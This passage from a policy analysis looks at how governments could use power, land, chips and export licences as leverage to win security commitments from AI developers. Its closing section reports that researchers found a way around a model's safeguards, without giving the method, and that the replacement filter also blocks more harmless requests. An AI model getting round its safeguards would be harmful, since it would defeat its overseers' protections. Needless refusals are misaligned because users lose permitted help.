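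A government could avoid this problem by doing the testing itself and giving the developer a certificate, though the United States has no such certificate. The owner of a large cluster would then only have to check the certificate before renting the cluster out, which is no harder than checking where a company has its headquarters.

A commitment from the developer would cover the data centers it rents as well as those it owns, but only if the developer agreed to make it. A holdout has made no such commitment, so a government that wants to influence it through computing capacity has to go through the companies it rents from.

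If a developer has refused what a provider's government wants, how well renting would work depends on how much capacity the developer needs. For a few thousand chips, it needs only one willing company out of about two hundred, and some of those will want nothing from the government that they could lose by renting to the developer. A campus on the scale of Shackelford would have to come from one of a few very large companies that deal with governments constantly. Renting is therefore a strong alternative for a developer that runs or adapts models of moderate size, but a much weaker one for a developer at the frontier.

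## Chinese developers and Huawei's chips

Chinese developers that can no longer rent American chips can turn to Huawei, whose Ascend processors are the leading Chinese alternative. DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI developers, already uses them to serve one of its models to the public. The main difficulty is getting enough chips. In 2026 Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing capacity as Nvidia, according to Epoch AI's *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026).

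### Serving DeepSeek's models on Ascend

On December 1, 2026, DeepSeek published the software that runs its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that the system already handles substantial live traffic. In a two-hour sample, the average request contained about 98,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Half of users waited less than 277 milliseconds for the first token of the answer, and the rest of the answer arrived at about 138 tokens a second, faster than anyone can read.

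These figures depend heavily on caching. DeepSeek had already processed 97 percent of the input in earlier requests and stored the results, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026), a Chinese news report. Each chip handled about 930,000 input tokens a second, but only 26,000 of those were new.

DeepSeek also calculated that each chip brings in about 118 yuan (roughly $17) an hour at off-peak prices. Epoch AI assumes that the chip costs around $20,000. At that price, a chip in constant use would earn back its purchase cost in about seven weeks, before the cost of servers, power and staff. DeepSeek can therefore make money with the chips it has, and its main problem is getting enough of them.

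This is a large change from 2025, when SemiAnalysis reported that DeepSeek still served most of its tokens on Western hardware. But DeepSeek hasn't given up Nvidia, as the same software also runs on its Blackwell chips.

### Training is still mostly on Nvidia

Training is harder to move to new hardware than serving. A copy of a finished model can answer questions on a fairly small group of chips, and if one group fails, others can take over. A large training run needs tens of thousands of chips to exchange results constantly for weeks, so one bad connection or software bug can hold up all of them. DeepSeek tried to train an earlier model, R2, on Ascend chips. Even with help from Huawei's engineers, it couldn't complete a run, and it went back to Nvidia.

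DeepSeek used both Nvidia chips and Huawei's Ascend chips to test a method for overlapping computation with communication between chips, according to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The method sped up ordinary serving by 50 to 73 percent, but the version DeepSeek published was for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. The report also describes a training system that builds on the one for V3, which DeepSeek trained on Nvidia chips. This suggests, but does not prove, that DeepSeek trained V4 on Nvidia chips too.

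Stronger evidence comes from the models themselves. Training starts with random numbers, which leave traces in the finished weights. In November 2026, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* reported on a search for hardware that could reproduce those traces. Six recent models from DeepSeek and three other Chinese companies matched Blackwell, while the companies' earlier models matched an older Nvidia generation. The researchers confirmed the match for DeepSeek's V4-Flash on physical chips.

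The match identifies only the hardware that created the initial weights. DeepSeek could have moved the model to other chips for the rest of its training, but it would have had little reason to. The traces probably can't show whether the chips were in China either, because a Blackwell rented legally in Malaysia should leave the same trace as one smuggled into Beijing.

Some training works on Chinese hardware. In June 2026 a Huawei-led team refined DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model on 1,000 Ascend 910C chips, according to James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. The team adjusted all the model's weights, but this was *post-training*, which refines a model after earlier training has given it most of its knowledge. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, reported that Chinese chipmakers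 were still struggling with training in general.

Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines this claim. DeepSeek also plans to rely on Chinese chips for future training, especially Ascend, according to 快科技's *DeepSeek V4.1 Pro或为2万亿参数* (2026), which cites The Information. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, expect DeepSeek to use mainly Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, or even 2027. That seems plausible for serving, but for training, Huawei would have to supply far more chips than it does now.

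### Huawei's data center in Horinger

Huawei owns one of China's largest AI data centers, in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) counted the cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much power the buildings could use, then used Huawei's sales to work out which chips were probably inside. Their estimate was about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, together equal to 81,000 H100s.

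That is about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2. The estimate has a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, but even the top of that range is only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. Cottier and Bye know of two other Chinese sites that probably match Horinger or slightly exceed it, so Horinger is a reasonable site to compare with Colossus 2.

Horinger would have been close to the world record for computing power at a single site in August 2024. That record has since doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the campus will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. If the record keeps doubling at this rate, Horinger will then have about 3 percent of the largest site's computing power.

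Lack of electricity is not the explanation. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes China's enormous construction of new power plants as its main strength in AI. But Huawei's chips also do less computing per watt. Horinger draws about 170 megawatts for its computers, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. On Epoch's figures, the first phase of Stargate UAE will need about 0.8 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, and Shackelford about 0.4.

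Matching Colossus 2 with the chips now at Horinger would take about 2.4 gigawatts of power. China could probably find that much for an important project. It would have more trouble finding the chips, because it would need about 1.5 million 910Cs, and Huawei had sold only 907,000 by the end of March 2026.

### Fewer chips, and weaker ones

Huawei makes fewer chips than Nvidia, and each chip is less capable. The table gives the median estimates for 2026 from the longer Epoch AI report that Somala and Bye summarize.

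| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips produced | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Total capacity, in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Peak speed of a leading chip (4-bit arithmetic) | 2 petaflops | 13.5 petaflops |
| Transistors per square millimeter, newest process | 113 million | 224 million |

Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and its average chip is about 15 percent as powerful, so the total computing power of its chips is just under 4 percent of Nvidia's. All the chips Huawei makes in 2026 would not be enough to build another Colossus 2.

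Each Huawei chip is weaker than Nvidia's because export controls keep the most advanced machines for printing circuits onto silicon out of China. SMIC, which manufactures chips for Huawei, has to use older machines and print the finest patterns in several passes, which is slower and more expensive. Even then, it fits only half as many transistors into the same area as TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's chips.

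Huawei could compensate by making each piece of silicon larger, but a larger piece is more likely to contain a defect. It made the pieces smaller in the Ascend 950, probably to avoid throwing away too many faulty chips. The 950 has two pieces of about 400 square millimeters each, compared with two of about 665 in the 910C. Huawei also connects more chips into a single system than Nvidia does. This helps with some workloads, but distant chips have to share connections that can become congested.

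### The shortage of memory

In 2026, memory limits Huawei's production more than silicon does. Leading AI chips need *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), stacks of memory chips that can feed data to the processor very quickly. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million foreign HBM stacks before US controls on them took effect, but Epoch expects the stockpile to run out this year. It estimates that little of Huawei's 2026 production depends on Chinese HBM.

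| Chip | Number in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Huawei designed the two versions of the 950 around this shortage. Reading a user's prompt takes a lot of arithmetic but little memory traffic, so the 950PR can manage with slower memory. Writing the answer means reading the model's weights from memory repeatedly, which suits the 950DT's faster memory. DeepSeek's December figures come from the 950DT, the scarcer version. DeepSeek reportedly wants 160,000 of them for a new data center in Inner Mongolia (Hart, 2026, *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*). That would be half of Epoch's estimate for the whole year and would add about as much capacity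 as Horinger has now.

DeepSeek is also reducing how much memory its models need. Its report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) is mainly about compressing the stored results that a model reuses as it generates text. Such methods make Huawei's chips more useful, but they work on Nvidia's too.

Epoch estimates that if Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM) alone, it would produce only about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1 percent of Nvidia's output. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories could supply, it would reach only 11 percent. Chinese memory makers are expanding quickly, but Nvidia's chips are also improving quickly. Under optimistic assumptions about memory, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, still fewer than Nvidia is likely to make in 2026.

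These comparisons may somewhat understate how good Huawei's chips are for serving models. Huawei's 2028 output would be about 3 percent of Nvidia's if measured by memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic. By Epoch's rough prices, the 950DT also offers as much bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300. But Nvidia's software is more mature and gets more out of the same hardware.

### Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips

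The American companies Google and Amazon design their own alternatives to Nvidia's chips, called TPUs and Trainium respectively. Google can connect 9,216 of its current generation of TPUs into one system. Developers that use these chips depend less on Nvidia's prices, waiting lists and terms.

But these chips don't free a company from US export controls, because the controls depend on a chip's performance, whoever designed it. The main threshold is 4,800 points of total processing performance, the same score that the November rental rule uses. An H100 has about 15,800, and the latest TPUs and Trainium chips are also well above the threshold. Google would need a license to ship TPUs to a country where Nvidia's chips need one. Having the chips made in Taiwan would not avoid the controls, which also cover many foreign-made chips that rely on American technology.

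No one needs an export license to buy chips in the United States, so switching to TPUs there doesn't make a developer less dependent on the government. Its data center still needs power, land and permits.

In-house chips would matter more if the government tried to work through Nvidia, for example by persuading it to sell first to developers that had accepted safety commitments. Google could refuse the commitments and keep building with its TPUs. A smaller developer that refused and had no chips of its own would have to rent them from Google or Amazon. The government would therefore need rules that covered every chip designer.

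American developers can't easily turn to Huawei instead. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world could violate US export rules, because Huawei had probably made them with controlled American technology. Huawei also has few chips to spare. In September 2026 it shelved its plans to sell AI chips worldwide because demand in China exceeded supply (Shilov 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). Its cloud business has since begun offering Ascend 950 computing overseas, which could eventually help a host country that wanted to be independent of the US government. For now, any chips Huawei uses abroad leave fewer for Chinese developers.

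### Do export controls build their own replacement?

Critics of the controls argue that they force Chinese companies to build an industry that will make the controls useless. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾平台生产级推理代码DeepInfer 已承接V4.1 Flash流量* (2026) traces China's push for its own chips to May 2019, when the United States put Huawei on a trade blacklist.

DeepSeek is good evidence for this argument. The same article relays a story from Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of another Chinese AI company, that Nvidia's Jensen Huang visited DeepSeek to ask its young engineers for technical advice and they suggested improvements to Nvidia's chip designs. Huawei now benefits from that expertise. Shan and Patel point out that Huawei has no frontier developer of its own to prove its chips, while DeepSeek can't buy the computing capacity it needs, so each supplies what the other lacks. On September 30, DeepSeek released Ascend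 versions of several of its main software tools, which any other Chinese developer can use.

Epoch agrees that this could become self-reinforcing. Developers push the chips hard and find weaknesses, Huawei fixes them, and more developers then find the chips worth using. But Shan and Patel consider Huawei's software already mature, while Epoch thinks it is years behind Nvidia's. DeepSeek's live service supports Shan and Patel's view on serving models, but the Blackwell traces in Chinese models suggest that Epoch is right about training.

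The critics' argument is weak mainly because Huawei already sells every chip it can make. Cutting off another Chinese company from Nvidia gives Huawei another customer, but no more memory or better chip-printing machines. The extra demand can still encourage investment in memory factories, though these take years to build and China wanted them anyway.

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a think tank that wants the controls to stay, estimates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. That fits Epoch's figures, since an H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100 and Huawei is on course to make fewer than one million H100-equivalents this year. But CFR overstates the gap when it says that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would not bring it to half of Nvidia's.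 On Epoch's figures, a hundred times this year's production would be 88 million H100-equivalents, nearly four times what Nvidia will make in 2026.

Selling more American chips might not stop the substitution either. Hart reports that the controls have made Chinese buyers avoid US chips even when licenses are available, which would make sense if they expect the US government to change its policy again. But Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training, whenever they can get them, for at least the next few years. Both are probably true, since a developer can want Nvidia's chips for its next model and still put its engineers to work on Huawei's because it can't count on the supply of Nvidia's.

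The critics are therefore right that withholding chips has sped up Huawei's software development and won it customers. But the policy also includes controls on memory and manufacturing equipment, which limit how many of those customers Huawei can supply and do the most to keep the gap large. If the United States relaxed these controls while still withholding chips, it would get the result the critics fear.

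A US offer of chips in return for safety commitments could be very valuable to a Chinese developer for the rest of this decade, because Huawei can't supply enough chips. But the developer would need Beijing's permission to accept, and would have to believe that the US chips would keep coming. Each time Washington changes the rules, that becomes harder to believe, and a smaller but dependable supply from Huawei looks better.

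## How far outside options weaken a coalition held together by incentives

The table compares the six routes as they look to a developer that has turned down a government's offer.

| Route | What it replaces | Time gained or lost | Extra cost | Who can use it | Whose permission it still needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas turbines on trailers (xAI) | Grid power, or a plant with a permit | About seven months or more gained at Southaven, about a year in Memphis | Lawsuits and possible fines; neighbors bear the pollution | Developers willing to run a plant and fight in court | State or county air regulator; ultimately a federal court |
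| Off-grid campuses | Grid power | Possibly years gained, though Project Jupiter is late | About $5 billion per gigawatt | Developers that lenders and builders trust as tenants | State air regulator; for some pipelines, federal agencies too |
| State and private land | A federal site | More than a year gained, if Shackelford and Paducah are typical | Very little | Almost any developer | Local and state authorities, or a public landlord |
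| Abu Dhabi | American power, land and capital | About even with Texas | Risk of war; the host pays much of the rest | Mainly US companies | The UAE, with Washington's tolerance |
| Rented capacity | Chips, building and power together | Gained for small clusters; the largest need ordering years ahead | The owner's profit | Anyone, for a few thousand chips; very few, for a whole campus | The chips' owner; the Commerce Department for large Chinese tenants abroad |
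| Huawei's chips | Nvidia's chips | Years lost for large training runs | More electricity and engineering work | Chinese developers, mostly for serving models | Huawei, and Beijing if it chose to direct the supply |

Developers that lacked power saved months or years by paying a few billion dollars or risking a lawsuit. Spending more would not have solved a shortage of chips, because Huawei has too few to sell at any price. Developers lose almost nothing by turning down a federal site, since private land is plentiful and often quicker to build on. The US government therefore has the least leverage from land, somewhat more from power and the most from chips, which it can withhold only from buyers abroad.

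Nearly every route still goes through a public body, though seldom one with any say over how a company guards its model weights.

### When a threat to leave changes the bargain

The inequality *C* ≤ *V* − *O* gives the most a government can demand, but how much it would get by negotiating is less obvious.

Suppose a deal between a government and a developer would create a surplus of 10. The developer takes its share as power and time, and the government takes its share as commitments. (This is a simplification, because a commitment that lowers the developer's payoff by 2 might be worth 20 to the public.) If the two are equally patient and neither has an outside option, they get 5 each.

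A common way to divide the value of a deal, based on John Nash's theory of bargaining, gives each side what it would have without one and splits the rest equally. If the developer now had an alternative worth 3, perhaps a site in another state, it would get 3 plus half of the remaining 7, or 6.5.

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An Outside Option Experiment*, consider this a naive way to treat alternatives. They analyze what each side would do at each step of the talks and conclude that an alternative matters only if the developer would really take it. Suppose the two sides are dividing 10. A developer that walks away to get 3 gives up the 5 it would get from a deal, so the government can ignore the threat and the split stays at 5 each. If the alternative is worth 7, the threat is believable, and the government has to concede 7 but has no reason to concede more, so it keeps 3. This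 is the *outside option principle*, and it predicted the results of their experiment better than the older method did.

The older method works if the developer receives the 3 during the disagreement and would lose it on signing. The developer is then in less of a hurry than the government, so it does get 6.5.

| Developer's alternative | Developer gets | Government gets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 |
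| An exit worth 3 | 5 | 5 |
| An exit worth 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Income worth 3 for as long as they disagree | 6.5 | 3.5 |

A campus in Abu Dhabi is an exit, at least if the developer would build it instead of an American one. Bridge power, such as temporary turbines at a site waiting for the grid, is closer to income during a disagreement, because the chips earn money while the talks go on. It is more useful in bargaining than its quality would suggest, since a plant too dirty and expensive to run for ten years can still power a site through a year of negotiations. Income from the developer's other campuses also makes waiting easier, but it doesn't count in the same way because it continues whether or not there is a deal.

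People also settle because they fear the talks will collapse. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) models this fear separately from impatience. If collapse is the main worry, the deal depends on what each side would have afterward, and even an exit worth 3 can bring the developer 6.5. American developers have some reason to expect a collapse, since Trump revoked Biden's leasing program about six months after it began. When a government's offers may not survive an election, its rivals' weak alternatives become more valuable.

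This assumes that the two sides haggle. An agency that publishes its lease terms and invites bids is closer to making a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If it can stick to its terms, a developer with an exit worth 3 should accept anything that leaves it at least 3, so the government can keep as much as 7, the maximum in the inequality. With this kind of offer, even a poor alternative reduces what the government can get.

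Whether an agency can stick to its terms depends partly on what it can do after a refusal. *Opting Out* (Sloof, 2005) compares talks where only the side answering an offer can leave with talks where the side that made the offer can leave too. In theory, whoever makes the first offer gets much more if it can leave after a refusal, and Sloof's experiment broadly supports this. An agency could use that freedom if it had several serious bidders for a site, but would struggle to if it had spent nine months finding a single partner.

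### What a government could ask for one gigawatt

Suppose that a government offers power for a 1-gigawatt campus, and that the developer could instead build its own plant for $5 billion. Each year of operation is worth $10 billion to the developer. There is no discounting, and a year lost at the start is lost for good, because the chips age while they wait. The most the government can ask, in billions of dollars, is

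*M* = 5 + *vd*

where *v* is the value of a year's operation and *d* is how many years later the private plant would be ready than the government's power. If the private plant would be earlier, *d* is negative.

If the government's supply and a private plant would be ready on the same day, the government's offer saves the developer the cost of the plant, so the government can ask for commitments that cost the developer up to $5 billion. If the private plant would be ready two years later, the government can ask for up to $25 billion. If the private plant would be ready three years earlier, the developer would refuse the offer even with no commitments attached, unless someone paid it $25 billion to wait.

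The $10 billion is close to Cleanview's low estimate of what a gigawatt of AI computing earns. The table also shows half that figure and the $100 billion a year that Holbrook and colleagues think a successful developer can earn.

| Value of a year's operation | Both ready together | Private plant two years later | Private plant three years earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $5 billion | $15 billion | −$10 billion |
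| $10 billion | $5 billion | $25 billion | −$25 billion |
| $100 billion | $5 billion | $205 billion | −$295 billion |

A higher yearly value makes the faster route more attractive, whether that is the government's or the private one. It also shortens the delay that makes the government's offer worthless, from six months after the private plant at $10 billion a year to 18 days at $100 billion.

Five billion dollars would pay for many guards, background checks and secure servers, and it is about 13 percent of what Epoch AI expects a gigawatt at Shackelford to cost. But if the security work delayed the campus, the same $5 billion would cover only six months of delay at $10 billion a year.

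The $5 billion may be too high. Holbrook and colleagues say that cheap grid connections at this scale no longer exist, because the grid is short of spare capacity and a new campus usually needs a new power plant. If the developer has to help pay for generation on either route, the government saves it much less, and the bargain depends almost entirely on timing.

Nobody knows in advance when either source of power will be ready. Suppose the private plant has a one-in-four chance of being two years late and is otherwise ready at the same time as the government's power. The expected delay is six months, which at $10 billion a year raises the most the government can ask for from $5 billion to $10 billion. Project Jupiter's troubles therefore strengthen the government's bargaining position, but only if the government's own dates are more believable. The Energy Department's Paducah campus is due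 to take at least 15 months longer than Shackelford from announcement to completion. With a gap of that length, the government's offer would be worth minus $7.5 billion per gigawatt.

### Five developers and one offer

A coalition needs several developers to accept. Suppose joining is worth 10 to each of five developers, but the conditions reduce that to 6. If their outside options are worth 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9, the first three join and the other two stay out.

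| Change to the example | What joining leaves each developer | Outside options of those that join |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 2, 4, 5 |
| Conditions cost 1 instead of 4 | 9 | 2, 4, 5, 7, 9 |
| Joining is worth 13 instead of 10 | 9 | 2, 4, 5, 7, 9 |
| The exit worth 7 falls to 5 | 6 | 2, 4, 5, 5 |
| The exit worth 9 falls to 7 | 6 | 2, 4, 5 |
| The exit worth 4 falls to 2 | 6 | 2, 2, 5 |

When meeting the conditions costs each developer 1 instead of 4, all five join, although the one whose alternative is worth 9 would do equally well outside. Whether this is progress depends on why the cost fell. If government agencies took over some of the work of screening staff and testing defenses, the coalition gets the same protection from more developers. If the government asked for less, total spending on protection falls from 12 (three developers spending 4 each) to 5 (five spending 1 each).

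Weakening a developer's outside option helps only if that developer is close to joining. If the option worth 9 is cut to 7, its owner still stays out, because membership is worth only 6. Cutting the option worth 4 doesn't add a member either, because its owner had already joined. A government that targets the options that are easiest to remove may therefore put a lot of political effort into it without gaining a member.

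### Why the strongest developers may stay out

The developers with the best alternatives are likely to be rich. A builder will risk billions of dollars on an off-grid plant for a tenant like OpenAI, but probably not for a startup.

If computing capacity were proportional to the outside options in the example, the three members would have 11 of the 27 units, or 41 percent. A coalition could then include most of the developers and still leave out most of the computing capacity. It would also leave out the models most worth stealing and most in need of testing.

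The strongest developers are the first to leave when the government is slow, but they could also be the first to join if it offered a faster route. A leading developer earns more from each gigawatt, so it would pay more than anyone else to get one sooner. In the one-gigawatt example, a two-year head start is worth $205 billion to a developer earning $100 billion a year, but only $25 billion to one earning $10 billion.

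Holdouts also make membership more burdensome, because members that spend time on security fall behind them. Suppose that in the original example each holdout adds 1 to the burden that the conditions place on every member. With two developers outside, the burden is 6 and joining is worth only 4. The developer whose alternative is worth 5 leaves, which raises the burden to 7. Joining is now worth 3, so the developer whose alternative is worth 4 also leaves. The burden rises to 8, and joining is worth 2 to the last developer, the same as its alternative, so it stays as the only member.

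In this version, reducing the value of the exit from 7 to 5 has a much larger effect. If four developers join, only one is outside, and the conditions reduce each member's payoff by 5, leaving 5, which is just enough to keep all four. But they have to join together, because when the coalition has only one member, no other developer would gain by joining alone. A government could address this by making the commitments binding only after enough developers had signed.

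### What climate treaties suggest

Economists have studied similar coalitions among countries that share a fishery or the atmosphere. No world government can force countries to honor an environmental treaty, so the treaty has to be in each member's own interest. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, found that when many countries share the resource, such treaties can achieve little more than the countries would without cooperating.

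A coalition passes Barrett's test of stability if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. *The economics of international agreements*, his report for the FAO, the United Nations food and agriculture agency, applies the test to ten identical countries that can each pay to reduce pollution. Treaty members choose the reductions that are best for the group, while each outsider does what is best for itself.

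| Countries in the treaty | Each member's net benefit | Each outsider's net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,800 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – |

Three of the ten countries sign the agreement. A fourth would get 5,600 by joining, less than the 6,200 it gets as an outsider. If all ten joined, each would get 20,000, but any one of them would then do better by leaving. The members make every country better off, and the outsiders gain the most because they get the cleaner air without contributing to it.

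AI security is in some ways like clean air. If three developers protect their models from foreign spies, the whole country is safer, including the developers that spent nothing. But a government can in principle keep a conditional input from outsiders, which makes the coalition more like a club.

*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015) lists four conditions for a successful club: there is something to share, each member gains even after paying its dues, the club can exclude or penalize outsiders at low cost, and no member wants to leave. In the paper's model of 15 regions, climate coalitions without penalties either are tiny or achieve very little. Adding a small uniform tariff on imports from non-members produces a large and stable coalition. With a 2 percent tariff, for example, staying out would cost the United States $10 billion a year.

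Clubs that offer power to their members don't meet the condition about outsiders. A government can keep a developer that refuses to join off federal sites, but it can't easily stop that developer from buying gas engines and renting land in Texas. The developer then loses only whatever advantage the club's power has over its own, which may be none.

Nordhaus's tariff works partly because it benefits the countries that impose it, but many penalties don't benefit whoever imposes them. The Pentagon relies on Grok, so cutting the electricity at Colossus 2 would hurt the government as well as xAI. Blocking chip exports reduces Nvidia's sales. Moving holdouts to the back of the queue for electrical transformers would be more like the tariff, because coalition members would get theirs sooner.

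Even a good penalty can only get members to accept moderate demands. In Nordhaus's calculations, low tariffs produce high participation when the carbon price required of members is about $50 a ton or less. A coalition of AI developers would presumably have a similar limit, beyond which members would rather accept the penalty than meet the conditions. Nordhaus also requires that no *group* of members could gain by leaving together. This matters for AI developers because two of them might leave and share an off-grid campus that neither would build alone.

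### Is help with energy still worth much?

To get power, developers have bought ship engines, paid premiums for places in a turbine queue and risked daily fines. This is the best argument for IFP's view that energy is the most valuable thing the United States can offer AI companies. Private power also gets harder to secure as developers need more of it. Holbrook and colleagues expect the US grid to run out of spare capacity in 2028, and report growing talk of unreliable on-site plants.

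Private power is also harder to build in some places. The 250-ton threshold for the strictest air-pollution review falls to 25 tons in Dallas and Houston, where smog is serious. A plant of about 26 megawatts would reach the lower threshold at the emission rate Holbrook and colleagues use as an illustration. A government that could bring firm power to such a place would be offering something developers can't easily build themselves.

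The same behavior can also be taken as evidence that it is too late for this bargain. Developers wanted power so badly that they found it, and more suppliers have since emerged to serve them. Specialist power companies accept contracts with firm penalties for late delivery or outages, which Holbrook and colleagues say utilities usually don't. A developer may therefore trust a delivery date in a private contract more than one promised by a government.

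This second view seems more accurate for the largest developers' next few campuses. Much less capacity is running than they have ordered, so many of those campuses could still be late. But most of the money and effort has already gone into private plants, so a government offer made now would have to be better than finishing a partly built plant. A developer that has already spent $4 billion of the $5 billion saves only $1 billion by accepting. The offer would be worth more for campuses developers have not begun to plan, especially once the best private sites are gone.

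Others would say that self-supply is exaggerated, because every substitute still needs some government's consent. The last column of the comparison table supports this view. Even Huawei's chips, which replace American ones, leave Chinese developers dependent on a company that Beijing can influence.

But a government gains leverage from its consent only if it can withhold it, and no single government controls all the routes. Holbrook and colleagues observe that developers now choose their jurisdictions almost as carefully as they choose their equipment. A county that made a gas permit depend on model testing would lose the project to another county. When federal officials got involved in xAI's case, they took the company's side.

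### Better offers and bundles

A government that wants more members can improve its offer. In the five-developer example, raising the value of joining from 10 to 13 brings in everyone. But the government must then give each developer an extra 3, or 15 in all, and 9 of that goes to the three that would have joined anyway.

Paying extra only to the holdouts would be cheaper. The developer with an option worth 7 needs an extra 1 and the developer with an option worth 9 needs an extra 3, or 4 in total. But the others would notice, and each would have a reason to hold out for the same treatment next time. Nordhaus warns of a similar problem among countries, where three might agree to divide a gain of 300 equally, but any two could then vote to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. No agreement is stable if the shares are always open to negotiation. A single published offer wastes some money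 but avoids this problem.

The offer also has to be open only to members. Help under Trump's July 2025 order is open to any large project, so making it more generous on the same terms would raise the value of joining and of staying out equally, and would not attract any more members.

Bundling several inputs can help when developers can replace different ones. Suppose that power and chips are each worth 5 to two developers, and that accepting the conditions means a loss of 4. One developer can replace 4 of the power's value but only 1 of the chips'. The other has its own chips but no good source of power, so it can replace 4 of the chips' value and only 1 of the power's.

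If the government offers only power, the developer with good power alternatives gives up 4 to get 5, and the gain of 1 doesn't make up for the conditions. Offering only chips fails with the other developer for the same reason. If the government offers both, each developer gives up alternatives worth 5 for inputs worth 10. The gain of 5 makes up for the conditions, so both join.

A government has to control everything in the bundle it offers. American developers can buy chips in the United States without permission, so Washington would need new legal authority before it could include them. It could more easily bundle electricity with transformers, federal finance and government contracts. A developer would find it harder to replace all of these at once, though a company with no federal customers would lose little by refusing the contracts.

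A bundle also gives the government more ways to punish a developer over something unrelated, such as a political dispute. Developers would see that risk as a reason not to join, so a large bundle may need narrower, clearer conditions than a small one.

### Conditions on private power plants

Governments could also make private power a weaker alternative by attaching AI commitments to the permits that private power plants need. A developer that wanted to avoid the commitments would then have to do without the plant or build it in a worse location.

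Existing law is badly suited to denying a power plant a permit because its customer hasn't signed a security agreement. Air permits cover pollution, and the Clean Air Act requires regulators to decide on a major plant within a year of receiving a complete application, as Holbrook and colleagues note. A state that refused a clean plant on those grounds would invite a lawsuit. Congress or a state legislature could change the law, but a state that acted alone would mostly send developers elsewhere.

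The federal government has some control over pipelines like Project Jupiter's. But attaching conditions to its approvals would give developers one more reason to build in Texas, where a pipeline that stays inside the state might not need federal approval.

National legislation could solve most of these problems by covering every large data center, whoever powered it. But the permit would then add little, because a Congress willing to require security from every large data center could require it directly from every frontier developer. Conditional permits make more sense as a way to give coalition members faster approval while everyone else goes through the ordinary process. Joining would then be more attractive only by the amount of time saved, and staying out would be no harder than before.

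### Closing exits

The outside option principle suggests closing off only the alternatives that are better for a developer than the deal it has been offered. Losing one of these would force the developer back into negotiation, while losing a worse one would change nothing. For a frontier developer in the United States, private gas power is probably the most important alternative, and also one of the hardest to close off. Renting a few thousand chips is a much smaller concern.

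The US government has mostly closed off outside options for Chinese developers. The November 2026 rule on overseas data centers removed, or at least threatened, their best alternative to buying American chips, which was renting them abroad. The rule still lets an American developer that refuses to join the coalition rent chips there.

Removing a developer's outside options brings in commitments only if the coalition has an offer the developer can accept instead. Chinese developers have lost access to rented chips, and the US government has not offered to restore it in return for safety testing. The pressure may slow them down, as the policy intends, but without such an offer it can't build a coalition.

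Developers' moves abroad are easier to manage while host countries depend on American chips. The United States could make a host's next chip shipment conditional on admitting only developers that have accepted certain commitments, though for the UAE this would probably mean reopening the July 2026 exemption.

### The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic

In June 2026 the US government used export licensing as leverage over Anthropic, a form of leverage unrelated to power, land or the supply of chips. On June 9, Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 went only to a small group of trusted partners for defending against cyberattacks. Three days after the release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company would need a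 license to export, re-export or transfer either model.

The requirement applied to any location outside the United States and to all foreign nationals inside it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). That included some of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig described the letter as the first known use of US export-control authority of this kind.

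Officials acted because researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. An administration official told Axios that the government had first tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) disputes how serious the problem was. The company tested several weaker models and found that they could identify the same software flaws. It nonetheless trained a new filter, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocks more harmless requests.

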